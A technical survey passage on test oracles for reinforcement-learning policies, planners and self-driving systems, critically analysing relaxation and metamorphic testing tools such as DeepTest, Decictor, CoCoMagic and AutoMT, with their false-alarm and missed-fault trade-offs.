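*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports slightly different figures for Highway: 631.6 of 650.1 bugs and 73.5 of 82.0 seed-bugs. The thesis estimates failure rates from 30 runs instead of 50.

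Estimating the failure rates can cause false alarms, which the proof doesn't cover. The policy that brakes at once behind the truck fails 30% of the time, as rarely as any policy can. Suppose it fails in 15 of 50 runs from t, and the oracle then adds a distant car that makes no difference. If each state gets its own random seeds, there is a 45% chance that the policy fails 14 times or fewer from the "harder" state, in which case the oracle reports a bug. After ten such additions, a false alarm is almost certain, and the oracle may try 500. Most added cars do make the task harder, which lowers the risk, but some of the 553.2 reports could still be false alarms. Eniser and colleagues leave a proper statistical test to future work.

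Running both states under the same seeds avoids this kind of error. Enişer describes NOMOS, a language for writing relations between several runs of a learned model. In a LunarLander example, the policy runs from a state and from its relaxed version under the same ten seeds, and must land successfully at least as often from the relaxed version. If it lands less often, it must have landed from the harder state and crashed from the easier one under at least one seed, which is a seed-bug.

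Enişer reports that at least half of the policy's failures in LunarLander were unavoidable. To measure this, the researchers took each state from which the policy crashed and searched the possible action sequences for up to 15 minutes. The proportion was high because a few random actions from the fuzzer can easily put the craft beyond recovery. The relaxation oracle reported an average of 59.1 seed-bugs in LunarLander and 13.3 in BipedalWalker. When the researchers compared failure rates over 50 runs, 98% of the LunarLander seed-bugs also counted as bugs.

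The thesis reports far more seed-bugs with the extended oracle, around 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. Slightly different deletions from a single passing test can produce up to 500 seed-bugs, so the totals are a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the policies have.

In Highway, the check for seed-bugs took an average of 0.4 seconds per state, compared with 10.1 seconds for the bug oracle. The fuzzer took 73 seconds to find a state new enough to add to the pool.

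Enişer also fed the reported states back into training. In Highway, the retrained policies had fewer bugs and earned as much reward as before. In LunarLander, bugs decreased only among policies that earned 3% less reward, and in BipedalWalker they did not decrease.

### What the comparison misses

The oracle misses a policy that is equally bad in both states. The late braker behind the truck crashes 50% of the time with or without the oncoming car, so the oracle reports nothing, even though braking at once would cut the rate to 30%. Moving the truck closer to create a harder state doesn't help, because a late braker never does better with less room. The method finds erratic policies that cope with one situation and fail in an easier one, but not policies that are consistently slow to react.

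A large change to the state can also make the comparison uninformative. If the policy crashes from t and the oracle adds ten cars, the policy will probably crash again. Likewise, a policy that copes with heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small change at a time. But small changes tend to produce small differences in failure rate, which are hard to measure with 50 runs.

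These limits cause missed faults. False alarms arise when the change isn't a relaxation, which can easily happen in realistic traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle starts the test beside the stalled truck, already in the oncoming lane, with two cars approaching and the slower one in front. It has five seconds to return to its own lane, and it does. The tester then deletes the slow car to make the test easier. In a simulator where drivers react to one another, the second driver now speeds up and arrives in two seconds, before any policy could get clear. Because the policy succeeds with two cars and crashes with one, the oracle wrongly reports a fault.

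Vehicles that replay recorded movements don't cause this problem because they don't react to the deletion, but they don't react to the ego vehicle either. With random traffic, deleting a car can change which random numbers the remaining vehicles get, so even runs with the same seed may no longer match.

Some relaxations rest on judgement even in simple games. Enişer argues that any decisions that keep the walking robot upright on rough ground will also keep it upright on smooth ground, but this is doubtful because the same joint forces produce different steps on different terrain. The bug reports can still be right. BipedalWalker involves no chance once a run has started, so they only require that some policy could cross the smoother ground, which is easy to believe.

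The method also does not yet cover traffic laws about what must happen before, after or within a certain time. These would need an extension, because the failure condition φ describes a single state.

### Measuring how much harder

People had to devise the relaxations for these games themselves. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically for classical planning. There, every action has a cost and a known, certain effect, and the policy has to reach a goal, such as delivering a set of parcels, at the lowest total cost.

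Here cπ(t) is the cost of the policy's plan from state t, which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal, and h∗(t) is the lowest cost of any plan from t. The state t is a bug if cπ(t) > h∗(t). As in the definition by Sievers and colleagues, this includes states where the policy's plan is only one step too long.

Their oracle uses a *dominance function* D, which gives a guaranteed limit on how two states compare:

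D(s,t) ≤ h∗(s) − h∗(t).

If D(s,t) is 3, reaching the goal from t costs at least 3 less than from s. If it is −2, t may be the more expensive state, but by 2 at most. A value of −∞ means that the function provides no information about the pair. The oracle reports t as a bug when

cπ(s) − cπ(t) < D(s,t).

Suppose t contains an obstacle that costs 2 to get around, and s is the same state without the obstacle, so D(s,t) is −2. The policy reaches the goal at a cost of 5 from s and 9 from t. The difference is 5 − 9 = −4, which is less than −2, so t is a bug. The cheapest plan from s costs at most 5, so the cheapest plan from t costs at most 7, but the policy's cost from t was 9. If it had been 7, the difference would equal D(s,t) and the oracle would report nothing.

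Here the tester learned something by making the task easier. The original method doesn't allow this because it requires s to be at least as hard as t. A dominance function can also find bugs in some policies that perform equally in both states. If D(s,t) is 3 and the policy spends 8 from each state, the difference of 0 is less than 3, so t is a bug.

The oracle computes D once per task by dividing the variables that describe the task into small groups, working out a dominance function for each group, and adding the results. This requires a complete description of every action's conditions and effects, which planning problems have but a driving simulator like CARLA doesn't provide.

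Eisenhut and colleagues use the function in two ways. The first, *state morphing*, follows Eniser and colleagues. It changes one variable of t at a time, keeps up to ten variants for which D is informative, and runs the policy from each. It stops a run as soon as its cost is too high for the run to prove anything.

The second, *bound maintenance*, reuses earlier results. For every state that the oracle has seen, it stores an upper bound u on the cost of the cheapest plan, starting with the cost of the policy's own plan. It then compares states with each other and lowers the bounds where it can, using

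u(t) ← min(u(t), u(s) − D(s,t)).

In the example, u(s) is 5, so u(t) falls from 9 to 7, and the oracle reports t because the bound is now below the policy's cost. If a short search later finds a plan of cost 4 from s, s is also a bug, and u(t) falls to 6. Finding one plan can therefore expose bugs in states that the oracle had already passed.

### Planners as oracles

The most direct way to show that a plan is suboptimal is to find a better one. Steinmetz and colleagues, who named the bug confirmation problem, did this with Aras, a program that tries to shorten an existing plan. Another of their oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and runs the policy from each resulting state. In tasks where every action can be undone, the goal is reachable from every state, so they also treated any failure to reach it as a bug.

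Eisenhut and colleagues compared all of these oracles except the shortcut with their own and with ordinary planners, using about 10,600 states from nine kinds of planning task. The policies were neural networks trained on each kind of task. The table gives the percentage of tested states that each oracle reported in six of the nine kinds of task. "Aras" includes a planner that takes over when the policy has no plan to shorten, and A* is a standard method for finding optimal plans.

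| Task | A* | Aras | State morphing | Bounds, no search | Bounds with search | Bounds and Aras combined | Any oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Gripper | 83.8 | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| MBlocks | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Satellite | 53.0 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
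| Transport | 34.4 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

These percentages are shares of all tested states, including those where the policy's plan was already the cheapest. Eisenhut and colleagues call them recall, which usually means the share of real bugs that a test finds. A score of 5.0% in Floortile may therefore mean that the oracle found nearly all the bugs, and 84.1% in Gripper doesn't mean that it missed a sixth of them. The last column is a better baseline because it counts every state that at least one oracle proved to be a bug. State morphing found 70% of these known bugs in Transport but only 13% in Gripper.

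The value of pure comparison varies just as widely. In Satellite, bounds without search reported almost as many states as A*, while in Storage they reported about a ninth as many. The combined oracle did at least as well as its parts in all nine kinds of task. It fell well short of all the oracles together only in Blocks, where it reported 34.7% of states and they reported 69.2%. The comparisons were faster than most of the searches. In Blocks, Transport and one other kind of task, the search-based oracles needed more than half an hour to catch up.

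A tester who has a simulator but no description of the actions can still search for a solution. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a planner that tries sequences of actions in the simulator until one reaches the goal. Such a sequence proves that the task was solvable. If a search with limited depth finds none, the task may still be solvable, as it may be when a reference policy fails.

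### Later relations for policies and robots

Gross and colleagues built Gimitest, an open-source tool for adding checks of this kind to any simulator with the usual commands for starting a run and taking a step. The tester writes code that runs before or after each command and changes the state or inspects the result. Gross and colleagues have not yet studied how Gimitest works with external simulators such as CARLA.

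On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the relaxation oracle found over 100 bugs by treating a smaller starting angle as easier. A smaller angle isn't always easier, though. If the pole leans left while swinging right, gravity slows the swing, and a pole that starts upright with the same swing falls sooner. The game's physics are deterministic, so the reported bugs are still real as long as the supposedly easier state is solvable, which it should be for small angles and speeds.

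*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) looks for wasted effort in robots that follow spoken-style instructions in simulated homes. In one case, a robot told to find the toilet took 367 steps. When told to head for another place first, it reached the toilet in 113 steps. Adding a stop can't make the shortest route shorter, so the first route was longer than necessary.

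The other relations work the same way. The robot should not finish sooner when the tester replaces one of its actions with an irrelevant one, imposes a stricter condition for success, or changes the colour of the furniture. In each case, the shorter run should also solve the original task, so a violation is evidence that the original task had a shorter solution. Four planning models violated the relations in 31.9% of tests on average, where a plan even one step shorter counted as a violation.

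Tappler and colleagues use metamorphic relations to test whether changing a policy's behaviour improves it. Their method extracts simple rules from a trained policy, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in the maze game Pac-Man. It then extends each rule by symmetry to cover the other three directions and runs the policy again with the extended rules enforced. If the average score rises significantly, the policy had learned the right response in one situation but not in its mirror image or rotation.

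In six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the extended rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rules. The results for five driving games are less clear, with a range of 5% to 16% and random rules doing better in three of the games. The significance test also passes up to 5% of rules that make no difference, so the lowest result, 5% on a plain highway, could be chance. Enforcing the best rules together gives stronger evidence. In a faster version of the highway game, it raised the average score from 48.1 to 193.8, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74.3. This shows that a better policy exists, but an average over many runs doesn't show which individual failures were avoidable.

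All these methods need someone to supply a relation or a full model of the task. The method of He et al. needs neither. It compares the tested policy with a second controller, a *challenger*, which learns only from recordings of the policy's own runs during fuzzing and trains much faster than the policy itself.

By default, the oracle reports a fault when the challenger beats the tested policy by any margin. In Acrobot, a policy must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height and loses a point for every step, so a challenger that finishes one step sooner triggers a report. The challenger was no better than the tested policy on average (−84.2 against −81.3), yet the oracle reported about 5,450 faults per two-hour run. Two equally good policies will each beat the other from many states, so a large count doesn't mean that the tested policy is poor. He and colleagues also suggest that a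 challenger's failure to win confirms that the tested policy is close to the best possible, but the challenger learned from that policy's runs and may have learned the same mistakes.

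## Expected changes in driving when the scene changes

A relaxation predicts only whether a run should end in failure, while most relations for driving predict how the car should drive. For example, rain should hardly change the steering, and a traffic cone beside the lane should not change the route. These relations can catch a car that drives badly without crashing. But two good runs are rarely identical, so the tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

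### Steering in rain and fog

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built an early tool of this kind, DeepTest. They used it to test three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online school. Each network takes camera images of the road and returns a steering angle. DeepTest alters an image, for example by adding rain or fog, blurring it, or brightening it, then runs the network again.

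The strict form of the relation requires the same angle for both images. That would produce many false alarms, because a car can safely steer a little more or less. Tian and colleagues therefore replaced it with

(θ̂ − θ_t)² ≤ λ × MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the original image, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ.

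With λ set to 5, this tolerance is wide. The networks express angles as a fraction of the 25-degree maximum. The Chauffeur network has an MSE of 0.06, so it may be wrong by √(5 × 0.06), or about 0.55 of the maximum, which is nearly 14 degrees. With its front wheels at that angle, a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase drives in a circle with a radius of less than 12 metres. On a straight road, the network could steer that sharply in the rain without triggering a report. The oracle allows larger errors in less accurate networks, so the limit for Epoch, which has an MSE of 0.10, is almost 18 degrees.

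The relaxed rule also no longer uses the network's angle for the original image, so it doesn't compare two outputs. A network that steers 10 degrees too far left in sunshine and 10 degrees too far right in rain can pass, even though its steering changed by 20 degrees. The tester now needs a correct angle for every original image, which metamorphic relations are supposed to make unnecessary.

The number of reports depends heavily on λ:

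| Tolerance (λ) | Simple changes, such as brightness | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues filtered out any setting, such as a particular level of brightness, that moved the network's MSE by more than 0.03. They did this because some changes, such as DeepTest's 30-degree image rotation, alter the correct steering angle. But the filter also removes a brightness level at which the network steers badly on most images, which is a fault the test should find.

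At λ = 5, DeepTest produced 6,339 reports, including those from a search that combined several changes. The researchers reviewed them by hand and found 130 false alarms, or about 2%. The rate was 8% for simple changes, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. A single network in fog produced 4,112 of the reports, and without the fog images the overall rate would be 5%. The review covered only reports at λ = 5, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 23,000 simple cases that the wider tolerance removed were real faults.

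### An object beside the route

A wrong angle in one image may not matter if the car corrects it in the next. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, compare whole drives instead. They look for *non-optimal decisions*, in which the car arrives safely but takes a worse route than it needed to. A test goes through these steps:

1. A person picks a seed scenario, runs it, and confirms that the ego vehicle took the best route.
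2. The fuzzer adds a vehicle or a traffic cone, removes one that it added earlier, or replaces one. It never touches anything that was in the seed.
3. The fuzzer plots the path of each new vehicle in two-second steps. It works out where the vehicle could go next, then excludes the area that the ego vehicle crossed during those two seconds in the seed, and the areas that other road users need. If no space remains, it abandons the addition.
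4. The simulator runs the new scenario. If the ego vehicle crashes or fails to arrive, the fuzzer discards the run, because ordinary checks already catch those failures.
5. The oracle lays a grid of two-metre squares over the map and lists the squares on each route. It divides the number of squares that the routes share by the number that lie on either route. If the result is 0.6 or less, it reports a non-optimal decision.

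When the oracle reports nothing, the fuzzer can mutate the scenario again. It prioritises scenarios in which the ego vehicle's path, speed, acceleration and heading differ most from those in the seed.

If a car moves into the next lane for a share x of the route and then comes back, the overlap is about (1 − x)/(1 + x), which falls to the threshold of 0.6 when x is a quarter. The oracle therefore ignores needless lane changes shorter than 25 metres on a 100-metre route and shorter than 100 metres on a 400-metre route, so the same detour can be a fault in a short test but acceptable in a long one.

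The grid can cause false alarms too. If a road runs parallel to the grid and the original route lies close to the edge of a row of squares, a shift of a few centimetres can put the car in the next row for the whole drive. The overlap then drops to almost zero, although an observer wouldn't notice the difference.

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in its built-in simulator, which gave it perfect information about its surroundings. They used six seeds, including turns, a U-turn and simple lane following, and ran each seed for four hours, ten times. Decictor reported an average of 63.9 non-optimal decisions across the six seeds. The researchers reviewed these reports and counted a decision as non-optimal only if every author agreed. They confirmed an average of 38.7, or 61%.

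If those confirmations are right, at most 39% of the reports were false alarms. The true rate is probably lower, because one dissenting author was enough to reject a report. If each of the six authors independently recognised 95% of real faults, all six would agree on only about 74% of them. The share of reports confirmed also varied widely between seeds. The authors confirmed all nine reports for the lane-following seed, but an average of only 1.1 out of 5.8 for another.

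When Cheng and colleagues replayed the original route in each new scenario, the ego vehicle could still complete it in 97.9% of the scenarios where Decictor had placed objects carefully, compared with 70.8% of those where a fuzzer had placed them at random. Yet they confirmed 57% of the reports from random placement, almost the same share as for Decictor. Blocked routes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rejected reports. More often, the new route was probably about as good as the old one.

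### Is a small detour a fault?

If the original best route is still available after an object is added, there is a good argument that it should still be the best, because the new object can only take options away from the ego vehicle.

The argument assumes that a route is just as good with the new object beside it, which isn't always true. In one of Decictor's scenarios, two obstacles stand near the exit of a junction. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and Apollo's car is 2.1 metres wide, so the car has 70 centimetres on each side when centred. Apollo treated the lane as impassable and used the next one. Cheng and colleagues count this as a mistake, since they consider 50 centimetres a safe distance. But a cautious human driver might also change lanes if the next one were empty, and a passenger might prefer it.

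The oracle also uses hindsight to judge Apollo's decisions. In another scenario, a slow vehicle was some distance ahead when Apollo was planning a lane change. Apollo predicted that the vehicle would stay where it was and chose a less efficient path, but the vehicle had moved by the time Apollo got there. The replay shows that the original route was open, but this information wasn't available when Apollo made its decision. A fair test would check whether the prediction was reasonable given what the car had sensed by then.

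Cheng and colleagues attribute 21% of the non-optimal decisions to poor predictions of what other vehicles were doing or about to do. Another 67% involve stationary obstacles, where hindsight matters less because the obstacle will still be in the same place when the car arrives. The dispute in these cases is mainly about how much room a car should leave.

### Needless stopping

A car that stops for a minute and then continues covers the same squares as one that never stopped, so Decictor doesn't report the stop. If the car stops permanently, Decictor discards the run as an ordinary failure to arrive.

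*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes PlanFuzz, a fuzzer that looks for scenes in which a driverless car needlessly abandons a manoeuvre. Wan, Shen and colleagues treat this as a security problem because an attacker could stop a car by leaving cardboard boxes beside the road. The tester writes *planning invariants*, each of which lists conditions on the surrounding objects under which the car must not abandon its current manoeuvre. During lane following, for example, a stationary object outside the lane must not make the car stop. PlanFuzz moves objects within those conditions and reports any scene in which the car abandons the manoeuvre anyway.

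Wan and colleagues found nine previously unknown faults in three open-source planners, with no false alarms. A planning invariant can be this reliable because whoever writes it can restrict it to clear cases, but it then misses faults outside those cases. For example, if an invariant covers only objects outside the lane, the oracle will not report a planner that stops for a box sticking 20 centimetres into the lane, even when there is plenty of room to pass.

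### Searching for a scene and a change together

Decictor needs a seed that a person has checked. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, let the search choose both the original scene and the change. Their tool, CoCoMEGA, tests InterFuser, a neural driving system that combines cameras with a laser scanner, in CARLA. They took 13 relations from earlier papers, whereas the later tool AutoMT extracts relations from traffic rules with language models. The relations fall into three groups:

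- Five require the car to slow by at least 20%, for example when a pedestrian appears ahead, when it starts to rain, or when day becomes night.
- Two require the steering angle to stay within one degree when the weather changes.
- Six require the steering angle to stay within one degree while the car avoids an obstacle, even if the tester changes the obstacle's size or speed, or the car's own speed or position.

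CoCoMEGA maintains one population of scenes and another of changes. It pairs members of each population with a small archive from the other, and simulates each pair's scene before and after the change. The score of a scene or change is the worst violation it has produced in any pairing. High-scoring members of each population produce its next generation. If a change exposes a problem in one scene, this method, called *cooperative co-evolution*, can try it in other scenes too.

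To measure a violation, the oracle compares the speed or steering angle in the two runs. The car may stop a little earlier in one run than in the other, so the oracle first lines up the two records, allowing limited shifts in time. It then averages the differences over the relevant period only, such as when a pedestrian is close. If the car travels at 10 metres per second in the original scene, it has to slow to 8 after a pedestrian appears. If it slows only to 9, the violation at that moment is 1.

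Averaging can hide a brief fault. Suppose the steering in fog differs by five degrees for a tenth of the run and not at all for the rest. With a tolerance of one degree, the violation is 4 during the swerve and −1 everywhere else, which averages −0.5. The run passes, although a five-degree swerve could take the car out of its lane.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues gave each method 200 simulations and repeated each experiment ten times. For the relations about slowing down, CoCoMEGA found an average of 3.8 distinct violations at moderate settings for severity and variety, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random search. No method found any violations of the two relations about weather and steering. InterFuser may handle weather well, as the researchers suggest, but the averaging would also have concealed short swerves.

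Three experts in the safety of driving systems watched videos of the 50 most severe violations and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each case involved a safety risk. Their average ratings were between 4.12 and 4.52, which suggests that the worst cases are worth a developer's time. The experts saw no milder violations and no runs that had passed, so their ratings don't give a false-alarm rate. They also saw speed diagrams that marked where each violation occurred, which may have influenced their ratings.

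### Which relations have to hold

Some relations follow from logic. For example, an extra stop can't make the shortest route shorter, a relation that Wu and colleagues used for household robots. Most of the driving relations are only plausible, and a good driver will sometimes break them.

| Relation | When a good driver breaks it |
|---|---|
| An object beside the best route doesn't change the route | The object leaves an uncomfortably narrow gap |
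| Rain or fog doesn't change the steering | The driver avoids standing water |
| The car slows by 20% in rain or at night | The car was already driving slowly |
| A larger obstacle doesn't change the steering | The driver has to go further around it |

The last relation is the weakest. If an obstacle grows by half a metre towards the car's path, a car that had left just enough room must steer further away from it. An oracle that uses the relation will flag this correct change as a fault, and will pass a car that keeps the same steering and scrapes the obstacle.

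The slow-down relation can also pass a worse driver and fail a better one. Suppose one car drives at 60 km/h by day and 48 km/h at night on the same road, and a more cautious one drives at 40 km/h day and night. The first car passes because it slows by exactly 20%. The second fails, even though it is slower in both scenes. A better relation would require a car to slow down only if its daytime speed is too high for the night, but someone would then have to decide which speeds are too high.

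Yousefizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that wrong or overly strict relations can cause false alarms, and they adjusted their thresholds after a pilot experiment. They argue that a relation doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. That is reasonable if a person reviews the reports, as with the 50 worst cases, but riskier if a developer counts violations to decide whether a system is improving.

### Comparing two versions

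Developers often want to know what an update has broken. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, extend CoCoMEGA to compare two versions of a system. The new tool, CoCoMagic, runs the original scene and the changed scene on both versions. If E_old and E_new are the sizes of their violations, the search looks for a large value of

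|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

The maximum removes negative values, so it doesn't matter by how much a version satisfies the relation. If neither version violates it, the difference is zero.

The CoCoMagic study compared the published version of InterFuser with one retrained for the study on additional data. In one test, CoCoMagic put a pedestrian on a crossing and changed the weather from clear to rainy. The original version slowed down and stopped at a safe distance. The retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian, for a violation of 1.14.

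This time there were 11 relations, none about weather and steering, and each method had 500 simulations and ten repeats. The average difference between versions was 1.55 in the cases CoCoMagic found, compared with 1.01 for the genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search.

Comparing versions cancels some of the errors that come from bad relations. If both versions violate a bad relation by the same amount, the difference is zero and the search doesn't pursue that case. But taking the difference also hides real faults that the two versions share. And if an update makes a car drive at 40 km/h day and night, when the old version slowed from 60 to 48 at night, the oracle will still report the safer version as the worse one because it doesn't slow down.

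Searches of this kind can also drift towards scenes that a car is unlikely to meet. CoCoMagic can penalise scenes that differ too much from about 800 recorded in earlier simulated drives, and can start the search from those recordings. Using both brought the tests 47% closer to the recorded scenes, but reduced the number of distinct cases by 34% and their average severity by 35%. Being close to a recorded scene makes a test more relevant, but doesn't make the relation any more likely to be right.

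The tool then fits a short list of if-then rules to the results to identify conditions, such as high speed in fog, under which the versions differ most. Four engineers found most of these rules easy to understand and useful for deciding what to test next. The rules could also help reveal a bad relation. For example, if nearly all violations occur when the car was already driving slowly, the 20% requirement is the likely cause.

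### Noise and traffic that reacts

A relation between two runs assumes that the change in the scene caused the change in the driving, but repeated runs of the same scene in CARLA can differ. In one analysis, Yousefizadeh and colleagues ignored differences below 0.25 because they usually came from randomness.

If a test's violation exceeds 0.2, CoCoMagic also runs the test twice more and takes the median of the three values. If noise alone pushes 10% of harmless tests over the limit, the median stays above it only when at least one repeat is also high. That happens 19% of the time, so the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to about 2%. But CoCoMagic doesn't repeat tests that pass the first time. If a real fault appears in half of all runs, the first run misses it half the time and the median discards a quarter of the remaining detections, so the tool reports the fault in only 37.5% of tests.

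A tester can measure this noise by running the unchanged scene many times and applying the oracle to pairs of those runs. Any violation is a false alarm, because the scene did not change. If steering often differs by two degrees between these runs, a one-degree tolerance is too strict for that simulator.

Repeating runs doesn't help when other drivers react to the change. Their reactions can break these relations, just as they break relaxations. If the fuzzer parks a van on the far side of the road, oncoming drivers may slow down to pass it and close the gap the ego vehicle used in the original run. Decictor mostly avoids this problem because its vehicles follow preset paths. With reactive traffic, the tester would have to check that the other vehicles still moved as they did before, at least near the ego vehicle.

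### A box behind the guard rail

Suppose the ego vehicle waits for a gap, crosses the solid line to pass the stalled truck, and pulls back in. The tester watches the run and accepts the route as the best one available. The fuzzer then places a cardboard box beside the truck, on the grass behind the guard rail. The box can't get in the way, so the ego vehicle should still take the same route.

If the ego vehicle now stays behind the truck permanently, a planning invariant about objects outside the road detects the problem. Decictor would discard the run, leaving the problem to be detected by an ordinary check for arrival or immobility.

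If the ego vehicle instead moves away from the box by pulling out 30 metres earlier, the verdict depends on the length of the route. On a 100-metre route, the overlap is about 0.54 and Decictor reports a fault. On a 200-metre route, it is about 0.74 and the run passes. In both cases, at 36 km/h, the vehicle spends three more seconds on the wrong side of the road. A tester who cares about those seconds would do better to compare the time spent over the line in the two runs, with a tolerance taken from repeated runs of the unchanged scene.

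By accepting the first run, the tester decided whether the ego vehicle should have crossed the line. The relation doesn't determine this, so every variation with a box, a bicycle or a cone behind the guard rail relies on the tester's decision.

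## Oracles drawn from documents, data and language models

In the test with the box behind the guard rail, a person had to accept the first run before the oracle could compare anything with it. A fuzzer that works through thousands of seeds needs a faster method, so testers have tried using traffic handbooks, recordings of past driving, and language models' judgements. Each can produce a verdict where nobody has written a rule, but they differ in the evidence a tester can cite when a developer disputes that verdict.

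### What stands behind a verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one. It sorts the oracles into seven categories by source of authority, meaning whatever one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. The examples in the table apply these categories to the stalled truck.

| Source of authority | Example | Studies |
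|---|---|---|
| Written description of intended behaviour | A law on crossing solid lines | 35 |
| The current software or its tests | The car waits now, so waiting is correct | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | A model watches the video and decides the wait was too long | 17 |
| Criteria from a person | A tester accepts the route | 7 |
| A separate implementation | A reference policy passed the truck | 5 |
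| An earlier version | Last month's version passed the truck | 2 |
| An obvious failure | The car hits the truck | 0 |

The last row is empty because the review covers only oracles that involve a language model, and detecting a crash doesn't need one.

The table omits "LLM as a judge" because the term describes how an oracle reaches a verdict, not what supports the verdict. Of the 22 studies that use an LLM as a judge, eight rely mainly on a written description and nine on the model's own knowledge. The same model can therefore give some verdicts that a tester can check against a document and others that nobody can check. Mughal and Bilal present their ordering of the sources as a conceptual argument; they did not measure error rates. Only two of the 83 studies concern driving.

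### From a handbook to a verdict

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, use driving handbooks as their authority. They picked out 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California, and built a tool, AutoMT, that turns each rule into a metamorphic relation. One rule requires drivers to stop at a steady red light before entering the crosswalk or junction. AutoMT handles it as follows:

1. Three language models each rewrite the rule in a fixed form: given a type of road, when the tool changes something, the car should respond in a certain way. Another model call scores the candidates on three yes-or-no questions, and AutoMT keeps the best. The result is that when AutoMT adds a red light at a junction, the car should slow down.
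2. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes a recorded clip of driving. AutoMT looks for a relation that suits the clip and prefers those it has used least.
3. An image editor paints a red light into the scene, and a video model generates a new clip from the edited image.
4. A driving network predicts speed and steering for the new clip. The oracle takes the median over the frames and reports a violation unless the speed is below a lower bound, which depends on how much the predictions of all six tested networks vary.

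The handbook requires the car to stop, but the relation requires it only to slow down, because AutoMT's fixed vocabulary has just four responses (slow down, turn left, turn right, or carry on as before). A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h and drives through the red light can therefore pass the test. The language models did not introduce this error, since Liang, Tan and colleagues used this rule and its translation as the worked example in their prompt. In one edited clip, the car slowed for an added red light and the oracle passed it, but human reviewers expected a full stop.

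Three specialists in metamorphic testing compared the relations with the rules. They judged that the two matched in about 93% of their ratings for Germany and 94% for California. They objected to a relation that requires a car to slow down at a speed-limit sign, since the car may already be below the limit. They also objected to one that requires a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, since a stationary car would then stay where it is. Liang and colleagues reply that the matching step avoids clips in which these relations make no sense.

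The AutoMT paper also compares AutoMT with simpler ways of producing the relations. The table shows the share of edited clips that passed automatic checks for the right type of road, a consistent relation and a visible edit.

| Source of the relations | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% |
| Language model without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| Language model with traffic rules but no fixed vocabulary | 31.5% | 19.6% |
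| Nine relations written by people | 50.4% | 38.8% |

Giving the model the traffic rules without the fixed vocabulary worked worse than giving it no rules. Freely worded relations called for detailed changes that the image editor couldn't make. The fixed vocabulary therefore probably accounts for much of AutoMT's advantage, even though it lost the word "stop". Hand-written relations still did better in Germany, although they produced only nine kinds of change and AutoMT produced 46.

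AutoMT reported violations in 9% to 28% of its clips, depending on the network and the country. That was more than the other methods in all 12 comparisons, but a bad relation also produces violations. Fifteen licensed drivers therefore reviewed a sample of 118 clips and judged whether the car's predicted speed or steering was reasonable. They agreed with the oracle in 66% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They rejected a third of its reports, and the oracle missed about two-fifths of the cases they considered faulty.

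The drivers also often disagreed with one another, so their answers are a rough standard. In one disputed clip, the scene turned snowy and the network kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers considered the speed safe.

### Laws as forbidden regions

The networks in AutoMT's tests only predict what they would do in the edited scenes and never drive through them. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from legal text, but its tool, SLaFE, tests Apollo in a simulator.

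SLaFE treats a violation as entering a forbidden region while certain conditions hold. For example, one law forbids vehicles from entering a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. The conditions are that a crosswalk exists and a pedestrian is walking on it, and the ego vehicle violates the law if it enters the crosswalk faster than a small speed ε. A language model first lists the road users, their states and the violation. Further prompts then fill in five fields: the ego vehicle's intended manoeuvre, the place, the states of the road users, the relevant position, and the map features the scenario needs.

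The fuzzer uses these fields to build starting scenarios and scores each one by

|D ∩ T| / |D|,

where D is the area the ego vehicle can still reach and T is the forbidden region. Suppose the ego vehicle can reach 200 square metres of road, 50 of them on the crosswalk. The score is 0.25. If the fuzzer adds a car that blocks 100 square metres of the legal area, the score doubles to 0.5. The fuzzer also changes the behaviour of vehicles that stand between the ego vehicle and the forbidden region.

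When the score is 1, the ego vehicle can reach only forbidden areas, so any policy would break the law. The search therefore favours scenarios that approach an unavoidable violation. A tester would need a separate check, such as a reference policy, to determine whether Apollo could have obeyed the law.

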